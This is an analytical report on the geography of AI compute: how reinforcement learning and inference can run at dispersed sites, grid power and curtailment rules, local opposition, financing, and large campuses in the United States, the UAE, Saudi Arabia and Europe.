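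How much of the computing this covers depends on how efficiently the chips run. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If the developer generates $k$ attempts for each one it trains on, and the chips reach a share $u_g$ of their peak rate when generating and $u_t$ when training, then generation's share of chip time is

$$\frac{2k/u_g}{2k/u_g + 6/u_t}.$$

If chips reach 5% of peak when generating and 30% when training, and the developer discards no attempts, generation takes 67% of the time. If the developer discards half the attempts, it takes 80%. But if the chips reach 20% of peak when generating, and the developer uses every attempt, generation takes only 33%. Utilization is hard to estimate from outside. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning as a whole in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix, compared with 15 to 35%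 for pretraining. Either range suggests that generation usually takes most of the time.

A remote site sends back its attempts and receives new weights. If each update uses 100 million tokens of attempts, at 10 bytes per token including the probabilities the update needs, the site sends 1 gigabyte. The weights of a 2-trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes at one byte each, which a 25 Gbps link would deliver in about 11 minutes. Microsoft's 300 Tbps link between Atlanta and Wisconsin could deliver them in about a twentieth of a second. The weights have to cross the long link only once per site, because the site can copy them to all its chips internally.

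If an update takes less than 11 minutes, the site with the slow link will work with slightly outdated weights. Developers can correct for this by comparing how likely the new and old versions of the model are to produce the same attempt $y$:

$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}.$$

If the new version is twice as likely as the old one to produce an attempt, that attempt counts double in the update. Developers usually cap this ratio so that a few attempts with very large ratios don't dominate the update. The correction becomes less reliable as the versions become more different, so a site can be a few updates behind but not hundreds.

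In 2025 Prime Intellect used this arrangement to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Contributors around the world generated attempts on their own GPUs and sent them to a central group of chips that computed the updates. Relay servers then sent the new weights back to the contributors. The model started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 76.6% to 78.8%. The run is good evidence that the logistics work over ordinary internet connections, but weaker evidence about the quality of the result, because the improvement was small and QwQ-32B had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning.

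Model updates still need chips that work in step. If generation takes 80% of the chip time, a reinforcement learning run on a million chips needs 200,000 of them for updates, and the other 800,000 can be anywhere. The tightly connected part is then a fifth of the size, but at the frontier it would still fill a large site.

### Why giant campuses also run inference

Inference and reinforcement learning can run at small sites, but developers can also run them at large ones. A company that has built a campus for training already has power, chips and staff there. Leaving the chips idle between final training runs would waste most of that investment.

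Developers also move chips between inference and training. According to an unnamed source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic schedules training around its customers' busiest hours. If customers keep 600,000 of a campus's chips busy in the afternoon but only 300,000 at night, the developer can use the other 300,000 for research every night at almost no additional cost. Reinforcement learning suits these gaps because a site can stop generating attempts at any time and lose very little work. If the developer instead ran inference at separate small sites, the chips freed at night would be scattered, so it could use them to generate attempts but hardly for pretraining.

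A training campus can easily change its purpose. SpaceX built its Colossus sites to train its own Grok models, but it now rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Citing SpaceX's stock market filing, inter.capital reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs until May 2029, though either side can end it with 90 days' notice. In *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许 cites analysts who believe that Anthropic pays three to four times the market price.

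Such a rental changes who uses the compute, but not where it is or who owns it. It also doesn't permanently remove the campus from training, because SpaceX could take the chips back within three months and use them for its own frontier run. The same analysts say that Google leased out its TPUs on long contracts without a similar right to take them back, and is now short of compute for its own models. A company that expects to need a very large training run later has good reason to keep control of a giant campus, even if tenants' customers use most of it in the meantime.

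A shortage of compute encourages dispersal, because developers take chips wherever they can find them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can generate is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens is growing about tenfold. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic used $5 billion of compute under short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026, roughly half its total. According to the company's filing, this short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts.

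Much of the $5 billion Anthropic spent on emergency compute may have gone to SpaceX, one of the most concentrated owners in the industry. At $1.25 billion a month, the SpaceX rental would come to $3.75 billion a quarter. That is three-quarters of the total, if Anthropic paid the full rate all quarter and counts a contract with a 90-day exit as short-term. The spending is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is picking up spare chips at dozens of small sites. When a developer needs a lot of capacity quickly, renting a giant campus from a willing owner is easier than using a hundred small sites.

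Over the longer term, Anthropic is relying on advance purchase commitments and leases, which Rijo puts at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. A supplier that knows years ahead that it can rent out a gigawatt can plan a large campus and save on permits, crews and contracts by building in one place. But suppliers could also meet such commitments from many medium-sized sites, and the total doesn't show how many sites they will use.

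The most dispersed part of inference is probably the part that developers leave to cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's models, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that serving the models this way took roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Microsoft's own use of OpenAI's models may have taken up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet. Cloud companies have data centers in many regions and can run a few racks of a popular model in each. The developer may be unable to use these chips for research, in which case they add to the world's AI compute but not to the compute the developer can train on.

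### What the split could look like in 2030

Epoch AI's figures on how developers divide their compute describe past years and don't extend to 2030. There is, however, an economic argument about where the split should settle. Ege Erdil argued for Epoch AI in 2024 that developers should spend comparable amounts on training and inference. A developer can often reach the same quality with a smaller model that it trains for longer, which is cheaper to run, or with a less thoroughly trained model that reasons for longer on each question. If $T$ is the compute for training and $I$ the compute for inference, one can write this trade-off as

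$$T^{a}\,I = K,$$

where $K$ is fixed for a given quality and number of users. The total $T + I$ is then lowest when $T = aI$. If ten times as much training saves a factor of ten in inference, $a$ is 1 and the best split is even. If it saves only about a factor of three, $a$ is 0.5 and training should get half as much as inference. Inference gets all the compute only if more training saves nothing.

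This argument makes it unlikely that training will shrink to almost nothing as use grows, because the more people use a model, the more a developer gains from training that makes it cheaper to run. But "training" here means only the computing that goes into the finished model. It excludes experiments, which take most of the R&D budget and which a developer might cut or expand for different reasons. A forecast that counts all R&D as training could therefore put training's share several times higher than one that counts only final runs, even if both use the same facts.

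Reinforcement learning may raise inference's share of compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, which cost more every time someone uses the model. But Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. Users have so far responded to lower prices by using much more inference, so total spending on it has not fallen.

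The size of the site needed for training depends on the absolute amount of compute, however compute is split between training and running models. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. If that doubled every year, which is slower than its recent growth, it would have about 56 million at the end of 2030. A final training run that used a fifth of them for its duration, the low end of the range for GPT-4.5, would need 11 million H100e, more than seven times what Colossus 2 has today.

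The largest training run could use a much smaller share of a developer's chips. Training Grok 4 took about 100,000 H100e, a sixth of what SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. A Claude model that took 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days would have occupied only about 3% of Anthropic's chips at that time. At 3% of 56 million H100e, a run in 2030 would use about 1.7 million, slightly more than Colossus 2 has, although better chips would fit that capacity into a site with less power. So even if 97% of a developer's chips were doing other work at scattered sites, its largest training run could still need a campus with as much computing capacity as today's largest.

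## Will more powered sites open in the United States?

A company that wants to build a campus the size of Colossus 2 first has to find more than a gigawatt of electricity. It can wait for a grid connection, accept one that lets the grid operator sometimes reduce its power, or generate its own. The choice affects how large the site can be and how soon it can open.

### Power supply and the size of a site

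Before a utility connects a large new customer, it studies which lines and substations it would have to add. It usually assumes that the customer will always draw full power, even in the few hours a year when everyone else's demand peaks. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University paper by Norris, Profeta and colleagues, says this assumption makes costly upgrades much more likely. Some utilities report waits of 7 to 10 years for a connection. Transformers took two to five years to arrive in 2024, up from less than a year in 2020.

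Connection queues favor medium-sized sites, because requests for 200 MW or more take the longest. The queues also make existing connections more valuable, because a rival that applies today can't easily overtake a developer that already has a gigawatt connection.

Transmission lines matter mainly for campuses several times larger than today's. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said in 2024 that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work", according to Epoch AI. China, India and the European Union have direct-current lines, some of which carry more than 10 GW. The United States has no lines that large, so its grid is better suited to several campuses of about a gigawatt than to a single one of 5 or 10 GW.

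Smaller contracts also have an advantage because utilities fear being left with unused power lines. But data center developers can remove that risk by guaranteeing payments to the utility. The law firm Orrick describes such agreements, which often last ten years, in its briefing *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). Amazon signed one for a planned site in Pennsylvania. These guarantees make large campuses easier to connect, but mostly for companies that can afford them.

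On-site gas plants let a developer open a data center before its grid connection is ready. Such plants supplied hundreds of megawatts to the first stages of xAI's Colossus. A plant of that size needs a large gas pipeline, which is easier to justify for one big site than for ten small ones. But as of 2025, Epoch AI knew of no AI data center that planned more than 1 GW of off-grid generation, and it describes such plants as a stopgap until the grid connection is ready. On-site gas therefore favors large sites near pipelines, up to about a gigawatt.

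### Room for flexible data centers

The American grid has a lot of spare capacity outside its peak hours. Norris and colleagues estimated how much new demand it could serve if the new customers cut their use when the grid was short of capacity. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 regional grid operators and utilities that together serve 95% of the country's peak demand. For each region, they treated the highest summer and winter demand in those years as the most the system could serve in that season.

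They then added a constant new load $L$ to every hour and counted the energy above the limit. The share of its energy that the new load would have to give up in a year is

$$c(L) = \frac{\sum_h \max(0,\; D_h + L - P_h)}{8{,}760\,L},$$

where $D_h$ is the existing demand in hour $h$ and $P_h$ is the limit for that season. If a region can serve 100 GW and gains 10 GW of data centers, they run at full power whenever other demand is below 90 GW. When other demand reaches 95 GW, they have to halve their use.

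The researchers increased the new data center load in each region until the data centers would have given up an average of 0.25% of their energy over the nine years. The regional loads add up to 76 GW, almost four times the total power of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks worldwide. PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Ohio, could add the most, at 13.3 GW, and Texas could add 6.5 GW. If the data centers gave up 1% of their energy instead, the national total would rise to 126 GW.

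The study covers generation but not the lines that carry the power. A region may have 10 GW to spare even if no single place in it can receive 1 GW. The study says its results are not an accurate estimate of how much load the system can add. But it also ignores the reserves that operators keep above past peaks, so generating capacity could be larger than it assumes.

Newer evidence from PJM suggests that some of the grid's spare capacity is gone. PJM's auction to secure generating capacity for 2028/29 fell 6.8 GW short of what it needs for reliable service, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*, a map and list of sites. Flexible data centers could still use power outside periods of peak demand, but they might have to cut back more often than the 2016–2024 figures imply.

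Whether compute disperses across sites depends more on the missing power lines than on the national total of spare capacity. If that capacity comes only in pieces of a few hundred megawatts, as at the gas plants in Epoch AI's 10 GW example, it favors medium-sized sites. A giant campus can also agree to cut its power use, but it is more likely to overload the lines around it, and a sudden cut there can disturb the local voltage.

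### What curtailment would do to a training run

Epoch AI describes the 0.25% as throttling GPUs for 22 hours a year. That figure converts partial cuts into hours of full shutdown. Norris and colleagues find that the cuts would be spread over about 85 hours a year and last 1.7 hours on average, which means around 50 interruptions. The average cut would be about a quarter of the site's power, and in 73 of the 85 hours the data centers could keep at least half their power.

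A training run on one campus could absorb these power cuts. Suppose all of a year's cuts happened during a 100-day (2,400-hour) run. If the chips slowed in proportion to their power, the run would lose the equivalent of 22 hours of computing, or 0.9%. If the developer had to stop the run in each of the 85 hours, it would lose 3.5%, plus the time for 50 restarts.

Synchronous training across regions could make the cuts more disruptive, because every site waits for the slowest. If a run used ten equal sites whose cuts never overlapped, one site or another would be short of power for 850 hours. With a fixed division of the work, the whole run would slow by a quarter during those hours and lose about 9% of its time. The developer could reduce the loss to about 0.9% by giving the affected site a smaller part of each batch. Decoupled DiLoCo, which lets slower sites contribute less, would have a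 similar effect.

The site might not have to slow down. It could switch to on-site generators, which the study counts as a reduction in grid use, or to batteries. At a 1 GW site, the batteries would have to supply about 440 megawatt-hours during an average interruption and much more during the longest ones. The developer could also send inference requests to another region.

Curtailment takes away far less computing than a delayed opening does. A campus that lost 0.25% of its computing to curtailment each year would take 400 years to lose as much as it gains by opening one year earlier. If agreeing to curtailment does shorten the queue, developers have a strong reason to agree to it at sites of any size.

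### New rules for flexible loads

Regulators have since made flexible connections easier to get, mostly without requiring them. In December 2025 the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered PJM to write clear rules for data centers next to power plants. According to Orrick, PJM responded with three kinds of service, two of them "non-firm", meaning the customer isn't guaranteed power when supply is short.

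The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, went further. In January 2026 FERC accepted SPP's plan for connection studies that support a decision within 90 days. In June FERC approved a service that lets a large customer connect without guaranteed power for up to seven years while the utility builds upgrades. A campus in that region could therefore start operating before the upgrades are finished.

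On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered all six regional grid operators it regulates to justify or change their rules for large customers. The orders cover flexible service as well as the costs of new lines and connections for data centers with their own generation. FERC proposed to define a large load as a single site with a peak of at least 50 MW, among other conditions. A 60 MW site and a 1 GW campus would both fall under the new rules, so the definition gives companies little reason to build medium-sized sites instead of giant ones.

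Attempts to make flexibility compulsory have had less success. PJM wanted to curtail large customers who didn't bring matching new generation, but FERC rejected most of the plan in October (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The commission found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. In November, PJM proposed to study new customers and new power plants together in a single year-long review. Other operators' filings focused on flexibility, transparent costs and customers who supply their own capacity (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). These filings are proposals, so they can't yet have brought many sites online.

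### The construction pipeline

In mid-November 2026, Epoch AI's data covered 76 operating AI data centers and 20 under construction with no part running yet. Some are outside the United States. Excluding the five largest, the operating sites average roughly 150 MW of IT power. New medium-sized sites are opening, but the largest American campuses are growing too.

The table shows the planned size of four of them. AIAIAI.FYI takes its planned figures from Epoch AI. These appear to include cooling and other overhead, while the current power figures do not. Abilene's "planned" figure is exactly 1.4 times its current IT power, even though the planned date has already passed. The table therefore converts the plans to IT power, assuming 20 to 50% overhead.

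| Campus | Planned total power | Planned date | Approximate IT power | Compared with November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,715 MW | May 2028 | 1,810–2,260 MW | 4.9–6.1 times |
| New Carlisle (Indiana) | 2,310 MW | March 2028 | 1,540–1,930 MW | 1.5–1.9 times |
| Colossus 2 (Tennessee) | 2,065 MW | February 2027 | 1,380–1,720 MW | 1.1–1.4 times |
| Prometheus (Ohio) | 1,328 MW | July 2028 | 890–1,110 MW | 1.3–1.6 times |

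Without the conversion, New Carlisle would appear to more than double and Abilene to grow by another 40%. Even with it, the four campuses together would add 2.3 to 3.7 GW of IT power by mid-2028, making them 1.7 to 2.1 times as large as they are now. Their share of tracked power would fall only if the other sites grew faster than that. If the 20 sites under construction supplied all of the other sites' growth, each would need roughly 400 to 700 MW, far more than a typical site has today. But many operating sites will also expand, and companies will start new ones.

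Some entirely new campuses are also very large. The first stage of Crusoe's Wyoming project, at 1.8 GW, would be bigger than any site now running. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The pipeline therefore includes new sites both smaller and larger than those already running, with no sign that developers are giving up on gigawatt campuses.

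Texas has the most tracked sites and by far the largest known queue for grid connections. By June 2026, large customers had asked its grid operator, ERCOT, for 438 GW, according to Walton (2026), in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*. Data centers accounted for almost 90% of that. The requests equal more than half of the continental United States' summer peak demand, so companies can't build all of the projects soon.

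ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026) reports that ERCOT itself says forecasts based on these requests are wrong. The queue is better evidence of how many developers want a place in line than of how many data centers they will build. In June, Texas regulators approved a new process that begins with a group of projects called "Batch Zero".

Less than two months later, on August 3, Governor Greg Abbott paused all new data center connections to the ERCOT grid until an audit was complete. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm BNEF that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion. That is only about 1% of the cost of building and equipping that much data center capacity. For a developer who needs chips running next year, the delay probably matters more than the added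 cost.

The audit covers every data center in the queue. Patel (2026) reports in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that projects may lose access to the grid if they don't disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community. Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that ERCOT aimed to finish by December. The audit may remove speculative requests and make room for serious ones. In the meantime, it favors companies like Oracle, whose Abilene campus was already running when the pause began.

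### Local opposition

Public opinion has turned against data centers. In a Gallup poll from March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area. A Pew survey from July and August found that 54% thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. AIAIAI.FYI reports both figures. The Gallup result is more relevant to siting because people's views of data centers in general can differ from their views of one nearby.

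Voters acted on these views in November. They decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers in 10 states, and Bloomberg found only one town that voted in favor of data centers, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The measures included bans, limits on megawatts, votes on the zoning of particular sites, requirements for voter approval and advisory questions, according to Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, names electricity costs and local control among voters' concerns.

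The election may also change state policy in Texas. Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor, had called for a moratorium on new data centers until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, who won a US Senate seat, wants Texas to end its sales tax exemption for data centers. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites an estimate that the exemption will cost the state about $3.3 billion. A moratorium would stop new sites of every size, while ending the exemption would raise the cost of buildings and equipment at both new and existing sites.

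Opposition was already stopping projects before the election. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that the research firm Relae counted 16 American data center projects stopped by community resistance in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew the other five.

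Relae put the planned investment at $64 billion, or $4 billion per project. If that figure includes chips, the average project would have had about 100 MW of IT power. If it covers only the buildings, the average would have been about 330 MW, at Epoch AI's figure of $12 million per megawatt. Either way, the typical blocked project was probably a medium-sized site rather than a gigawatt campus. Opponents stopped a total of between 1.7 and 5.3 GW in three months, though some of those projects might have failed anyway.

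### More small sites or a premium on permitted ones

Opposition could push a developer toward smaller sites, which use less land and power and may attract less attention. A limit on megawatts per site would force this. Spreading a plan across several sites also reduces the risk that one local decision ends all of it. Suppose each community has a 70% chance of approving a project, independently of the others. A company that proposes one 5 GW campus has a 30% chance of getting nothing. If it proposes five 1 GW campuses, that chance falls to 0.2%, but it has only a 17% chance of getting all five.

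The expected capacity is 3.5 GW in both cases, so the better choice depends on what the company needs. Five sites suit a company that can use whatever capacity it gets, for inference or for training over fast links. A company that must have 5 GW in one place can't meet that need with five separate sites. The calculation assumes that communities decide independently, but after the November votes, one town's refusal may well encourage other towns to refuse.

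Opposition can also concentrate compute, because a ban on new sites usually leaves the existing ones running. A campus with permits, a grid connection and room to expand then becomes hard to copy. A company that needs capacity may pay the owner a high price or put its next building there instead of looking for another town.

There is more evidence of this second effect so far. Much of the growth planned for the largest American campuses is at sites that already operate, such as New Carlisle and Fairwater Wisconsin. Anthropic is also renting SpaceX's chips, reportedly at several times the market price, which suggests that companies will pay extra for working sites. But the rent includes chips that were available immediately, and developers had planned much of the expansion before opposition peaked, so neither example clearly shows the effect of permits.

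Clear cases of the first effect are harder to find. Microsoft put its two Fairwater campuses far apart because of land and power rather than local resistance, and both are very large. Relae's figures count the projects that ended, but not what their developers did next. A developer who withdraws from one town might return with two smaller sites, move a full-size campus to a friendlier county, or give up. If many blocked projects come back as smaller ones, more sites of 50 to 200 MW should appear over the next year or two.

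A campus that already has permits can also face opposition. A photograph accompanying Ruddock's article, taken two days before the vote, shows a sign supporting a data center ban outside a home near Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio. Prometheus is expanding in stages, and each new building or gas plant may need another permit. An owner that has finished most of its construction gains more from a local ban than one that has only begun.

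### Financing after the fall in AI shares

Investors became more cautious in the fall of 2026, when shares in AI and data center companies dropped. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had about $50 billion in debt and a bond yielding around 15%, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Stocks Fall as Investors Reassess AI Expansion Timeline* (2026). A company that borrowed the full $38 billion for a gigawatt campus at that rate would owe $5.7 billion a year in interest, compared with $1.9 billion at 5%.

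The change in financing has hit smaller builders harder. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) summarizes Financial Times reporting. CoreWeave's shares fell 23.6% in one week in October. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, and Firmus, an Nvidia-backed Australian company, postponed or suspended plans to list their shares. The British company Nscale has a $45 billion contract with Anthropic, but Anthropic may be able to cancel it if Nscale can't finance its West Virginia data center or deliver it on time.

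Large projects have had delays too, mainly for other reasons. Some of the Stargate sites that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank are developing had problems with power and permits. Oracle warned its partners in September that power might arrive late at a site in New Mexico, though it kept the planned opening date. At least 47 large American projects were delayed, withdrawn or refused approval in 2026. Relae's count covers only projects that local opposition ended, so the two counts don't measure the same trend.

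The biggest companies also depend more on outside money than before. In June, Epoch AI expected the five hyperscalers' combined capital spending to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. In August, based on a case study of Anthropic, it still thought financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to frontier compute. That assessment came before the October sell-off, but the trouble since has been worst among companies with much weaker finances.

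Expensive borrowing therefore seems more likely to concentrate ownership than to shrink the largest campuses. Some executives expect the hundreds of "neoclouds", young companies that rent out AI chips, to dwindle to between seven and ten. Their data centers could remain, because a half-finished site with a grid connection would be valuable to a hyperscaler, which could buy and complete it. The compute would stay in the same place but belong to one of the largest owners.

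## Will campuses outside the United States take a large share?

A developer that faces a grid queue, a hostile vote or an audit in the United States can look for power in another country. The five largest campuses in November 2026 were all American, and a foreign site would have needed more than 636 MW of IT power to rank among them. Governments and companies have announced many foreign campuses larger than that. One of the most advanced is in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

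### Stargate UAE

In May 2025, the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a first stage of 1 GW, with the Emirati AI company G42 leading a consortium of American partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

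Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reports that G42's subsidiary Khazna is developing the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* says G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them. If so, the project would spread compute across countries and owners, but the user would be a developer that already has more compute than almost anyone else.

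The first 200 MW at the UAE–US AI campus were due in 2026. On November 18, Epoch AI still counted no operating compute there. On December 8, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that the first phase was complete, with two buildings and 200 MW. Al-Ittihad's *«جي 42» تستكمل مرحلة إنشائية رئيسة في مجمّع الذكاء الاصطناعي الإماراتي الأميركي* (2026) carried Khazna's announcement the same day and referred to major construction stages.

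A finished building may not have chips running in it yet. Epoch AI allows three months after construction to install all the servers at a Huawei data center in China. With the same allowance, OpenAI would get the full 200 MW around March 2027, or sooner if Khazna installed the racks during construction. Epoch AI estimates that the two buildings will hold 253,000 H100e, about a sixth of what Colossus 2 had in November.

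Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 1 GW and about 2.02 million H100e in January 2028. That would be more than a third above Colossus 2's capacity in November 2026, though the largest American campuses will have grown by then too. The date is uncertain. Epoch AI's latest satellite image, from November 2025, shows two partly built buildings and no clear sign of others. The projection includes eight more 100 MW buildings, and the first two took about a year and a half. At that pace, Khazna would have had to start the last of the eight by about July 2026, when a war had been under way for five months.

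### The limit of 100,000 chips a year

The projection also depends on how many chips G42 may buy. Evertiq's *US to allow UAE to import millions of Nvidia’s AI chips* (2025) summarizes a Reuters report on a preliminary agreement from May 2025. The agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year through 2027, and possibly until 2030. G42 could get 100,000 of them a year, and the rest would probably go to American companies.

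Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips count as about 2.5 H100e each, according to Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. With such chips, the first 200 MW would need about 101,000 of them, almost exactly one year of G42's quota. The full gigawatt would need

$$\frac{2{,}021{,}000\ \text{H100e}}{2.5\ \text{H100e per chip}} \approx 808{,}000\ \text{chips},$$

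or eight years of the quota. If G42 sent its entire quota for 2025, 2026 and 2027 to this one site, it would have 300,000 chips. At 2.5 H100e each, they would add up to 750,000 H100e, or 37% of the projection.

Faster chips could close part of the gap, because the reported limit counts chips rather than computing capacity. To close it fully, each of the about 199,000 chips left in G42's quota after the first 101,000 would have to provide 8.9 H100e, three and a half times as much as a B300. According to Fortune (2025), G42 could buy the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s over the whole deal, which is also less than the site's projected total.

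American ownership would solve the problem more easily. The UAE's total quota of 500,000 chips a year would cover 808,000 chips in less than two years, so Oracle or another American company could own most of the chips and rent them to OpenAI. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE (*US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*, The Star, October 2025). The limit therefore restricts who can own a large campus there more than it restricts the campus's size.

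It is unclear whether the limit still applies to G42. In July 2026 the Commerce Department dropped the license requirement for G42's chips, but described the new access as consistent with the May 2025 agreement.

### The war and the 5 GW plan

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf countries that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

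The war does not seem to have delayed the first two buildings much. Semafor reported in October 2025 that they were on schedule to open in 2026, and in June 2026 TradeArabia still expected them to be operating before the end of the year (*Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*).

Anonymous sources told Reuters in September that the UAE would probably replace the planned single 5 GW campus with a network of data centers across the country. The first gigawatt would stay where it is, with added protection against air attack. Officials were considering air defenses, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan. G42 said work on the campus was progressing as planned.

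If the sources are right, a giant campus will be split up because of military risk, even though land and power would have allowed it. With enough fiber, OpenAI could still use several of the new sites for one training run. The UAE is only a few hundred kilometers across, and Nvidia has trained a model synchronously across sites about 1,000 km apart.

### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Humain plans more than 6 GW of computing capacity and says it is on schedule despite the war, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

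Its current projects are much smaller:

- Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).
- In October Humain invited bids for a 100 MW site in Riyadh that it could expand to 200 MW. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) puts the contract at about $1 billion.
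- Humain also expanded a deal with Nvidia by 84 MW, of which 50 MW is for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

Even if none of these overlap, they add up to 284 MW, less than 5% of the 6 GW plan.

Humain also has to find money and customers. It wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 66 MW of data center capacity, including chips, though Humain could borrow more against it. Hancock (2026) reports in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that the company is also preparing to list its shares and could struggle to secure customers.

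In October, the cloud company Nebius became the first customer for Humain's campus at Neom, the development zone that includes Oxagon (Arab News, *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, 2026). On present evidence, Humain is building several medium-sized sites, and its gigawatt campus is still mostly a plan.

### Europe, India and Malaysia

The best overview of most other regions is Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI. It estimates that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute today, measured in gigawatts, down from 6 to 7% in early 2025. It projects that this share will rise to 8% in 2028 and fall back to slightly above 5% in 2031.

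The forecasters estimated European and world capacity separately. For Europe, they listed known and announced AI data centers of at least 10 MW and assumed that companies will build most of them. This gives about 2 GW at the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW in 2031. For the world, they started from an April 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, which expected 435 GW by 2030. They lowered it, mainly because the supply of the lithography machines that print advanced chips can't grow fast enough. In their forecast, world capacity rises from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031, when Europe's share is 5.7%.

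Europe would have to build very quickly to reach a peak share of 8% in 2028. Even if world capacity only quadrupled to 120 GW by then, Europe would need 9.6 GW, nearly five times what the forecasters expect it to have at the end of 2026. Its starting share may also be lower than 5%. World capacity is currently growing about 2.2-fold a year, according to the forecast. At that rate it would reach 66 GW at the end of 2026, and Europe's expected 2 GW would be 3% of the total.

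The later fall may come partly from the method. Companies usually announce a site a few years before it opens, so today's list probably includes a larger share of the sites opening in 2028 than of those opening in 2031. The forecasters acknowledge that some plans aren't public yet and some announced sites may never be built. The forecast is better evidence that Europe's share will stay small than that it will peak in a particular year.

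The table gives the forecasters' figures for the places with the largest plans. The figures for France and Norway are each country's forecast share multiplied by the European total of 21 GW.

| Place | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nordic countries | Most of Europe's AI compute today; about 1.9 GW in Norway by 2031 | Operating and growing |
| France | About 7.8 GW by 2031, including gigawatt-scale projects | Mostly planned |
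| Portugal | Gigawatt scale by 2031 | Planned |
| India | Projects of 3 GW, 1 GW and 1 GW | Announced |
| South Korea | Projects of 3 GW and 1 GW | Announced |
| Canada | Projects of 2.4 GW and 1.2 GW | Announced |
| Brazil | Projects of 1.5 GW and 1 GW | Announced |
| Malaysia | Several hundred megawatts per site | Planned |

Malaysia's data centers cluster in Johor, the state next to Singapore. The sites planned there suit cloud customers, and many are medium-sized by American standards. India's 3 GW project would be larger than any campus operating today, but it has only been announced.

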